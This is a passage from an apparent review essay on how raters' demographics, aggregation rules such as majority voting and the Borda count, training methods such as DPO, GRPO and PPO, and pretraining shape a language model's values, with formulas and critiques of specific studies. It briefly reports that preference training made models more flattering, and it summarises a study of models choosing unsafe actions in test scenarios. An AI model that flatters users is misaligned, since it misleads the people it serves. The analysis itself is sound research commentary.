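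DPO learns from pairs in which one answer has a higher rating than the other. Suppose that most people would rate two answers 3 and 5 for emotional awareness. A strict rater who marks everything down by one point gives them 2 and 4, which still shows a preference for the second answer. A generous rater who marks everything up by two points gives both a 5, the top of the scale, so DPO can't learn a preference from that pair. Two groups of raters could therefore give the same number of ratings but produce different numbers of pairs that DPO can use.

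The published figures don't show which explanation is right. If generous groups had given less informative ratings, their members would probably have agreed with each other less. For toxicity, agreement beyond chance was 0.38 among both women and men, which counts somewhat against this explanation of the gender result. Agreement on toxicity was higher among Black raters (0.44) than among White raters (0.35), and a little lower among conservatives (0.33) than among liberals (0.39). But the comparisons by ethnicity and politics were about emotional awareness, and agreement on that could be quite different.

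Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness are closer to those White and liberal raters would give. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores about 85% of the time. A better check would be to ask Black and conservative raters which of the trained models they find more emotionally aware. If they preferred the models trained on their own group's ratings, those models would have learned the group's standards, and using a single score for everyone would have hidden this.

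*PLURAL* (2026) comes closer to this test. It trains each model on preferences from one country, has the model respond to 900 open-ended dilemmas, and measures how closely the responses match that country's profile in a separate study of national cultures. The preferences are synthetic, though, derived from survey respondents rather than from raters comparing answers.

If generous ratings are the problem, developers could reduce it by measuring each rating against the rater's own average, and they would have no reason to recruit fewer Black or conservative raters. The correction would be very rough here because each person gave only five ratings.

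### How much data each method kept

Ali and colleagues found that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity far more than using only unanimous ratings, and concluded that disagreement contains a useful signal. But raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set covered only about 260 of the 1,761 answers, while the full set had 5,475 ratings. A model trained on a twentieth of the data will usually improve less. To separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of dataset size, the researchers would have to train on an equally small random selection of ratings.

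The amount of data can't explain majority voting's poor result in the same way, because three of the methods kept exactly one rating per answer.

| Method | Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
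| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | 0.039 |

Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, with a third as many ratings. Majority voting did barely better than choosing one rater at random, and often amounted to the same thing, because each answer had only about three raters and there were five possible ratings. If three people rated an answer 1, 2 and 5, there was no majority, so the researchers picked one of those ratings at random. They did the same whenever an answer had only two raters and they disagreed.

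These results are a good argument against majority voting in very small groups. They are weaker evidence that minority opinions make models safer, because averaging worked nearly as well even though it blends those opinions into a single number.

### A panel chosen by lottery

Ali and colleagues compared opposite groups, while Sana and colleagues asked whether a model improves when its raters resemble the public. They chose raters from the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable comparisons, using sortition, a method from citizens' assemblies that selects people by lottery while meeting quotas. The quotas matched the US adult population on gender, age, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, to within a tenth of each target share. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas at once had 145 people.

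Many panels of 145 would satisfy the quotas, so the lottery gives each person a probability of selection. The researchers' procedure makes the lowest of these probabilities as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The average is about 10%, but people from groups that are scarce in the pool have a higher chance.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone and weighted each person by their probability of selection. They also trained one model on the full pool without weights, and another on PRISM's sample of the US population. All these models started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had not yet trained to act as an assistant.

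To test the models, the researchers generated 40 questions for each of the 75 principles from the US public. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers shuffled before each ranking. Each model's score in the table is the average number of the other four models it beat.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
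| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's model beat it 52.0% of the time. The order was the same for Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues concluded that representative raters produce models that better reflect the public's values.

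### Why representativeness can't explain the hard panel's lead

The researchers' own proof makes the large win hard to attribute to demographics. Let L(i) be the average training penalty on rater i's comparisons, and let π(i) be that person's probability of selection. Training on a panel of 145 minimizes the sum of its members' L(i), divided by 145. Averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, each person counts in proportion to how often they are selected, so the expected penalty is

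(1/145) × [π(1)L(1) + π(2)L(2) + … + π(1394)L(1394)]

The probabilities add up to 145, so this is exactly the soft panel's weighted average. Hard panels are on average as representative as the soft panel, but against the full pool, the hard panel scored 11.8 percentage points above an even split and the soft panel scored 2.0 above. If representativeness were responsible for the improvement, the two should have performed similarly, and the soft panel might have done slightly better because it has ten times as many comparisons.

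Sana and colleagues suggest that their lottery protects people with rare combinations of characteristics. But the soft panel uses the same probabilities, so it would protect them too.

Repetition is a likelier cause. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so the smaller datasets were repeated more often. Training made two passes through the full pool's comparisons, about 12 through the US sample's and about 20 through the hard panel's. The models trained on the two small datasets beat those trained on the two large ones, which fits this explanation. The starting model was not yet an assistant, so many passes over the same conversations may have taught it to give better answers in general, and GPT-5.2 could have favored those answers under almost any principle.

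The researchers checked whether the small datasets had changed the models more. They retrained the hard panel's model for fewer steps, until its parameters had moved about as far as those of the full pool's model, and its score barely fell, from 2.46 to 2.44. The size of the change is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the shortened run still went through the panel's comparisons about 12 times.

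Luck could also explain the result, since the researchers drew only one panel. By chance, its 145 members may have written unusually good questions or judged the answers with unusual care. The quotas probably didn't select for care. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that demographics hardly help predict which PRISM participants give inconsistent ratings, and that inconsistency depends on how a person responds to a particular subject. The confidence intervals don't account for chance differences between panels, because they come from resampling the test questions, not the panels. Repeating the experiment with several panels, and with random groups of 145 people chosen without quotas, would address both luck and repetition.

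The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, because a British Protestant, for example, could fill the place of an American one. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, while 27 were in the United Kingdom and the rest elsewhere. Yet the hard panel's model matched principles written by Americans better than the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time, which suggests that living in the country was not what mattered most.

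The soft panel and the full pool make a fairer comparison because they use the same people and conversations. Weighting raised the win rate from 50% to 52.0% (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). Demographics may not explain all of this small improvement, because the soft panel also corrected for how many comparisons each person gave. In the unweighted pool, people who gave more comparisons had more influence. Training a model with that correction but without demographic weights would show how much of the two-point gain came from demographic composition.

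### Training on a person's own preferences

Both experiments relied on a language model to judge the results. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had people do it. Two years after the original project, they invited PRISM participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models about four subjects without knowing which model was which:

- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters, already trained by Meta as an assistant
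- the same model with further DPO training on the pooled preferences of PRISM's participants
- a personalized version, trained on the same data but with a short learned code for each participant, so that it could adapt to that person's past choices
- a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions, based either on demographics or on a longer summary of their preferences

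| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on the pooled preferences produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Adapting to the individual added only 1.46 points. That difference was statistically significant in the ratings, but not in participants' rankings of the four models after talking to them. Changes in participants' preferences are unlikely to explain the small gain, since 92% said what they wrote in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their views.

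Models given demographic details about the participant, such as age, gender and employment status, did worst, with an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for models given the longer summary and 65 for models with personalized training. Much of the gap came from answer length, because models given written descriptions wrote shorter answers and participants liked longer ones. Still, there was no sign that giving a model someone's demographic profile helped it please that person.

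Length also accounts for much of the pooled model's success. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, and both trained models wrote longer answers than the standard one. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably, while the personalized model's remained significant. Individual tastes may therefore account for a larger share of the improvement not due to length than the raw ratings suggest.

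Training also made the models more flattering, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points on a similar scale. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait. If most groups share these preferences, changing the mix of raters won't remove the traits.

The researchers also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, giving it each person's profile and conversations. It identified the person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69% of the time. Over the whole group, GPT-4o got the order of the four models nearly right but swapped the top two. The judges in the other two experiments had the easier job of applying fixed definitions or principles, but GPT-4o's errors are still a reason for caution about differences as small as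 the soft panel's two points.

### What the personalized model implies about composition

A model personalized to one person is tailored more narrowly than a model fitted to a demographic group. If fitting a model to one woman's own choices adds only 1.46 points, fitting it to women in general might add less. Kirk and colleagues had expected that training on people with contradictory preferences might make the model worse for everyone, but they found no such "diversity alignment tax".

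This reasoning has limits. The personalized model learned from only a few dozen judgements per person. A few hundred women could supply thousands, which might teach a model something that one woman's record is too short to reveal. The pooled model had also seen every returning participant's earlier choices, so if people asked about the same subjects again, it may already have learned to answer in the way they liked. An average gain of 1.46 points could also hide larger gains for people with unusual tastes.

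*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* showed that PRISM's answers vary too little to teach a model some common values. This may also have limited what both models learned, and the same limitation applies to Sana and colleagues' panels. A dataset with more varied answers might produce larger differences in both experiments.

The experiment also can't show that a diverse pool is better than a uniform one, because none of the four models learned from a uniform pool. The pooled model beat a standard Llama that was not trained on PRISM's data, so its advantage could come from the extra training, the conversation topics or the diversity of the raters. To isolate diversity, the researchers would need to train another model on the same number of comparisons from a uniform group, such as young British graduates, and have a varied group of people judge it.

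## How the training stage and method change the effect of a group's share

Ali, Sana, Kirk and their colleagues all used raters' judgements at the same stage, when the model learns from preferences. By then a model has already learned from web text and usually from example answers. Changing who supplies the judgements can have a large effect or almost none, depending on what the model learned earlier and on the training method.

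### Example answers set a model's stances early

Bhatia and colleagues tracked how models' stances changed during training. They started with four pretrained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved copies at regular intervals as they trained them further. They asked each copy questions about immigration, abortion and other topics to measure how much, and how early, the average probability of supportive, neutral and opposing answers changed.

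The study compared two popular sets of example answers for SFT. WildChat records real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Alpaca pairs everyday tasks with answers written by a language model. Both are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifted the smaller Llama model's opinions on immigration in the direction its training data leaned. SFT on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Of the examples relevant to immigration, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

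Language models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the demographics of human writers can't explain the difference between the datasets. But the result suggests that when people write the examples, their opinions could have a strong effect.

Bhatia and colleagues then gave the models preference training on two standard datasets: UltraFeedback, labeled by a language model, and HH-RLHF, labeled by Anthropic's human raters. They concluded that this caused "minimal to no" drift in values. That conclusion is fair for DPO on UltraFeedback, which changed the probability of any stance by at most 0.13 on the three topics they tabulated, but less so for two other methods, which raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27.

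There is some evidence of the same pattern in much larger models. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2026) applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only and released versions scored similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers warned that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. Their tests also covered only safety behaviour, not opinions on contested subjects.

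### The value gap

Preference training changed so little because, as Bhatia and colleagues found, the chosen and rejected answers in the standard datasets mostly expressed the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. The researchers call the difference in values between the two answers the value gap.

A simplified reward model shows why the gap matters. Suppose an answer's score is

r = a × style + b × stance

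where stance runs from −1 (opposing) to +1 (supportive), and training adjusts the weights a and b. Let Δ be the difference in stance between answers A and B, p the share of raters who choose A, and P the share the model currently predicts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each training step changes b in proportion to

(p − P) × Δ

If one answer supports immigration and the other opposes it, Δ is 2, and a larger share of raters choosing the supportive answer raises b. If both answers support it, Δ is 0 and b doesn't change, so the model learns nothing new about immigration from that pair, whoever the raters are. Lily Zhang and colleagues encountered the same limit with PRISM's answers.

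To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues widened the gap by having a Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 requests from the standard datasets. They labeled the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred throughout the other. Switching from the first version to the second is like replacing raters who all support the position with raters who all oppose it.

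The effect depended on the training method. With DPO, supportive data raised the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, while opposing data moved it only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. With SimPO, a related method that largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, the increase in support was 0.15.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common way of training a language model against a separate reward model, hardly changed the model's support, which moved by 0.00 with supportive data and by −0.02 with opposing data. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting point made the model move more. So if the developer sets a strong penalty, replacing every rater may have almost no effect, even when the answers they judge differ sharply in values.

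### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Bhatia and colleagues used unanimous preferences, so their results can't show what happens when a group's share rises from, say, 40% to 60%. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the share in steps.

They used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to compare Democrats with Republicans, more educated people with less educated people, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each question, they took the most common answer in each group as that group's opinion. They set aside half of the questions and produced 25 rewordings of each of the others, which gave 2,500 training examples for political party.

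The researchers then made 11 versions of the data, raising the first group's share of the examples from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models (Llama, Qwen and OLMo, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on each version in five ways. All five began with SFT, because the models first had to learn to answer with an option number. One used only SFT, and the others added DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. When there were several stages, the earlier ones used an even mixture of the two groups' opinions, and the first group's share varied only in the last stage.

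To measure the result, they counted the questions on which the model's answer matched the first group's opinion (n₁) and those on which it matched the second group's (n₂). The agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data. If p is the first group's share of the examples, then

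amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5
amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

For example, a Llama model trained with SFT on 60% Democratic opinions had a score of 0.72 for agreement with Democrats, an amplification of 0.12. With 40% Democratic opinions, the score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14 in the Republican direction. Raising the Democrats' share by 20 percentage points therefore raised the score by 0.46.

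The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three base models and three pairs of groups. A question is "covered" if rewordings of it appeared in training. The highest possible average is 25 points, because a model cannot lean past 100%. A model trained on 90% Democratic opinions, for instance, can lean only 10 points further.

| Training stages | Covered questions | Other questions |
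|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |

On questions covered by the training data, the models exaggerated the majority opinion. The training method mattered more than the base model or the pair of groups, which fits Ali and colleagues' finding that DPO and GRPO produced quite different models from the same ratings. The models still exaggerated the majority opinion when general-knowledge questions outnumbered the opinion examples by five to one.

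On questions that training had not covered, the models still leaned towards the majority group, but usually by less than the data did. Their answers changed most as the group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and further increases made little difference. If the models had copied the mixtures exactly, their agreement scores would have been 27 points from an even split on average. For political party, the actual distance was about 35 points on covered questions and 19 to 26 on uncovered ones. For education, it was only 9 to 14 points on uncovered questions.

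When models were also trained to write out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores roughly matched the mixture on covered questions and varied less with it on other questions. So reasoning mostly removed the exaggeration, but a group's share still affected the answers.

One robustness check makes all of these figures harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. The models had apparently learned to pick certain option numbers at least as much as the opinions next to them. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect slightly after SFT alone and considerably after some other training sequences. Essays written by a chatbot have no option numbers, so the same mixture might affect the opinions in them quite differently.

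### Why a small majority can become a large one

Some amplification comes from counting only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned to give the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would match its data exactly, but its agreement score would be 1 because the Democratic answer would always be the most probable. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for all five sequences, and fell most for SFT alone, but it didn't disappear.

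DPO can also exaggerate a majority in the probabilities themselves. Written as a formula, its score for an answer is

r = β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

where β is a number the developer chooses. Suppose a share p of the raters prefer answer A to answer B. Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and solving for the best fit gives

odds of A over B = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

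Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. If the model starts with even odds and 60% of the preferences favour A, the best fit has odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model would choose A over B 98% of the time. With SFT, the best fit would choose A 60% of the time. Training normally stops well short of the best fit, but the formula shows that DPO pushes the model to favour A more strongly than the data does.

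GRPO has a different weakness, which is that it learns only from differences among the rewards for answers to the same question. In this experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward favoured one group's opinion with probability p and the other's with probability 1 − p. Always giving the majority's answer earns the highest average reward. But if the model already picks one option 95% of the time, all eight answers will be the same about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ = 0.66), which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from. This may be why GRPO amplified least when it came after DPO, which had made the models very confident.

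### Why real raters would have less effect

The way Liu and colleagues built their data made a group's share matter more than it usually would. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 of the 1,498 survey questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They also gave every example from a group that group's most common answer, as if all Democrats agreed, although the two groups' actual answers were spread quite similarly on many of the questions.

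Suppose instead that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans prefer answer A. Raising the Democrats' share of the raters from 40% to 60% then raises support for A by 2 percentage points, from 49% to 51%. In the experiment, the same change in share would alter 20% of the training examples, ten times as many.

DPO could in principle restore much of that effect. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to choose either answer, the best-fitting model's chance of choosing A rises from 40% to 60% when the share of raters who prefer A rises from 49% to 51%. The two answers would have to differ in the relevant opinion, many raters would have to judge similar pairs, and training would have to come close to the best fit. In ordinary preference data, the two answers often don't differ in that opinion.

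### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether recruiting a more balanced set of raters can correct a model that already favours one group. They took 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each one further on the same range of mixtures.

With a second round of SFT, every model reached an even split when opposing opinions made up somewhere between 40% and 60% of the mixture, however strongly the model had leaned before. With DPO, a balanced mixture changed the models little, and those with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing opinions.

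The DPO formula predicts this, because when p is 0.5 the term in brackets is 1 and the final odds equal the starting odds. DPO on balanced preferences therefore keeps the model's existing opinion, whereas SFT on balanced example answers replaces it with an even one. Since developers usually train on examples first, a balanced pool of raters in the preference stage won't necessarily correct an imbalance from the examples.

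Combining DPO and GRPO made correction even harder. The researchers repeated the test with Qwen and OLMo models, for 33 starting points in all. Training with SFT, DPO and then GRPO exaggerated new data the least, but it also preserved old preferences the most. With this sequence, 17 of the 33 starting points could not reach an even split with any final mixture, compared with 10 when GRPO came before DPO.

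Even a successful correction may be easy to undo. In a test on Llama models trained in two stages, Liu and colleagues removed half of the changes that the final stage had made to each model's parameters. In models that the final stage had switched from Republican to Democratic answers, 59% of the Democratic answers became Republican again, compared with 1% in models that had favoured Democrats from the beginning.

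### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher" model. Liu and colleagues made pairs of Llama teachers with opposite preferences and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They trained three small student models on these answers, without any answers to opinion questions, and then gave the students the opinion survey.

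The students leaned slightly towards their teachers' side. On covered questions, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on average, and their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student. The effect appeared even with the mathematics problems, where the students learned from written solutions rather than option numbers.

A gap of this size would rarely matter by itself, but teacher models can pass on much more when their answers do contain opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers. If so, whatever shaped GPT-3.5, including its developers' decisions and its raters' choices, also influenced models built by other developers.

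### What pretraining contributes

A reward model is meant to represent raters' preferences, but it starts as a language model with associations from its pretraining text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those associations survive training on raters' preferences. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

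In the team's earlier work, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to "Freedom". The new study tested 10 leading reward models on 54 versions of the questions, using psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement and about relationships. When asked about good things, the models built on Llama ranked words such as "success" and "skills" higher than those built on Gemma did, and words such as "friends" lower. The original pretrained models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

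The researchers then trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Overcoming the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more, far more than Sana and colleagues' full pool contained.

More comparisons did not always remove the differences between reward models. Those built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's method preserves more of the original language model. All of these results come from very short answers, and Christian and colleagues trained only small models themselves, with 2 or 3 billion parameters. Still, they mean that two companies could hire the same raters, start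 from different language models, and end up with reward models that favour different things.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly compared the influence of the base model with that of the feedback. They trained models in all eight combinations of base model (Qwen or Llama), feedback dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and training method (DPO or PPO). The models then chose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

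Most of the change happened in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback made the models more informative and HH-RLHF generally made them kinder, but Qwen models stayed more informative than Llama models whichever data and method the researchers used. The choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the choice of feedback. The researchers started with versions that Alibaba and Meta had already trained as assistants, so some of the lasting difference may come from those companies' own examples and raters rather than from pretraining.

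Political opinions may also originate in pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the text used to train three families of open models. Every dataset had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with ratios from 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. For OLMo 3, they could compare the model with its training data at each stage. Across eight policy issues, the model's stances already had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with those in the data before any supervised fine-tuning, and 0.96 after it.

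Those correlations can't show which stage was responsible, because the pretraining, SFT and preference data all leaned the same way on each issue. The estimates are also rough because they rest on only eight issues (the 95% confidence interval for the 0.91 correlation runs from 0.59 to 0.98).

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that pretraining can have lasting effects, though on a different kind of behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. About 1% of one model's text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave all four models identical SFT and DPO and had them choose between a safe and an unsafe action in a range of scenarios. With a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and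 harmless, the model with the extra documents chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The effects of early text are not always so easy to predict. Another of the four models was trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. On the scenarios those documents covered, it chose the unsafe action slightly more often than the ordinary model before SFT and DPO, but less often afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on descriptions of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct later.

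## How the rule for combining judgements decides whose count

Two companies could recruit very different raters and still end up with almost the same model if the aggregation rule removes most of a minority's judgements before training. Another rule might give the same minority a large influence, or even a veto.

### What majority voting does to a minority

Suppose 30% of a pool prefer answer A and 70% prefer answer B. If the developer asks one randomly chosen rater about each comparison of this kind, A wins about 30% of them. If the developer asks five raters and keeps only the majority's choice, A wins only when at least three of the five prefer it. When a share p of the pool prefers A, the probability of that is

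10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.3, this is about 16%. With more raters per comparison, it falls further.

| Share of the pool that prefers A | A wins with one rater | A wins with a majority of 5 | A wins with a majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | below 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

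Majority voting makes the composition of the rater pool matter less while a group is small and more once the group approaches half of the pool. Suppose everyone in one group prefers A and nobody else does. Raising the group's share of the pool from 10% to 30% adds 20 percentage points to A's share of the labels with one rater per comparison, 15 points with a majority vote among five raters and only 2 with a majority vote among 25. Raising the group's share from 40% to 60% still adds 20 points with one rater, but 36 with five and 69 with 25.

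*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects take a majority vote before they fit a reward model, because they treat disagreement as noise. With enough raters, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

### What a single reward model does with mixed opinions

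Developers can skip the vote and train the reward model on every judgement. This keeps the minority's labels, but the reward model still has to give each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who would prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers in the set.

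Training raises or lowers an answer's score until the average win rate that the model predicts for it matches the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
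|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Majority voting favours A, which beats both other answers. The reward model gives its highest score to B, which nobody ranks last. B's supporters need a third of the pool to put B on top under the Borda count, and half under majority voting. If the developer raised their share from 30% to 40%, B would become the winner under the Borda count but not under majority voting.

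Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers with strong but narrow support. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. The Borda count also makes the result depend on which answers the raters happened to see. If the developer added a reworded copy of C to the example, B would win another contest and would need supporters in only a quarter of the pool to come first, even though no rater had changed their mind. Near-copies are common because language models often phrase the same answer in several ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer still has to decide how similar two answers must be for it to apply.

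Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose 60% of people value answer X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while the other 40% value X at 0.1 and Y at 0.9. If everyone always picks the answer they value more, X wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even though its average value is only 0.40 and Y's is 0.66.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for poorer students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little time and may cost the others a great deal of money. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average value of answers from users' comparisons of them,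 however many comparisons there are.

Ratings on a scale could in principle solve this, because the average of people's ratings reflects how strongly they feel. But a developer who relies on ratings has to assume that a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another, and some people rate more generously than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to intense preferences would let the people with the most extreme preferences have the most influence.

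### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how large this loss can be. They measured it as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could have given its users to the average value the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half the average value that was possible.

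The results depend on several assumptions:

- Each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1.
- Each person chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own values multiplied by a number β that is the same for everyone.
- The analysis covers one request at a time, with a fixed set of possible answers and unlimited comparisons.
- The model can learn to give any mix of those answers, within whatever limit the developer sets on drifting from the starting model.

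When β is low, people often choose inconsistently between options they value almost equally, so their choices carry information about how strong their preferences are. In the example of X and Y, with a β of 5, people who mildly prefer X choose it only 62% of the time, while those who strongly prefer Y choose it 98% of the time, so Y wins overall. With a β of 20, even people with mild preferences choose fairly consistently, and X wins again.

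If each person gives only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For the Borda count without a penalty for drifting, Gölz and colleagues proved that distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
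|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof of the lowest possible figure shows how a minority can lose. In its example, β is 10, and about 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. Every comparison between the special answer and another splits evenly, because the minority reliably chooses the special answer while the majority, who barely care, choose almost at random. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish the special answer from the rest, even though its average value is five times as high (0.091 against 0.018).

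Nash learning from human feedback does as well as any rule can by this measure. It treats training as a game between two models and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. It uses all the head-to-head results rather than reducing them to one score per answer.

Standard reward-model training and DPO do worse once the developer adds a limit on how far the model can drift. Their distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound for some ways of choosing which answers to compare. A reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, so if nearly all comparisons involve one answer that the final model can hardly ever give, the reward model may rank the remaining answers wrongly.

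Gölz and colleagues constructed these worst cases to make the rules fail, and nobody knows how close ordinary preference data come to them. Distortion also measures how well a method serves users on average, so a method with the best possible score could still serve a small group badly.

Collecting slightly more information from each person may help more than changing the rule. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person, linked to that person, can be enough to identify the types of people in the pool, if preferences have a fairly simple structure. One comparison each is not enough to distinguish indifference from an even split. A developer who already stores an identifier for each rater could use this with little extra effort, although the standard methods ignore the identifiers. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

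### Keeping the disagreement

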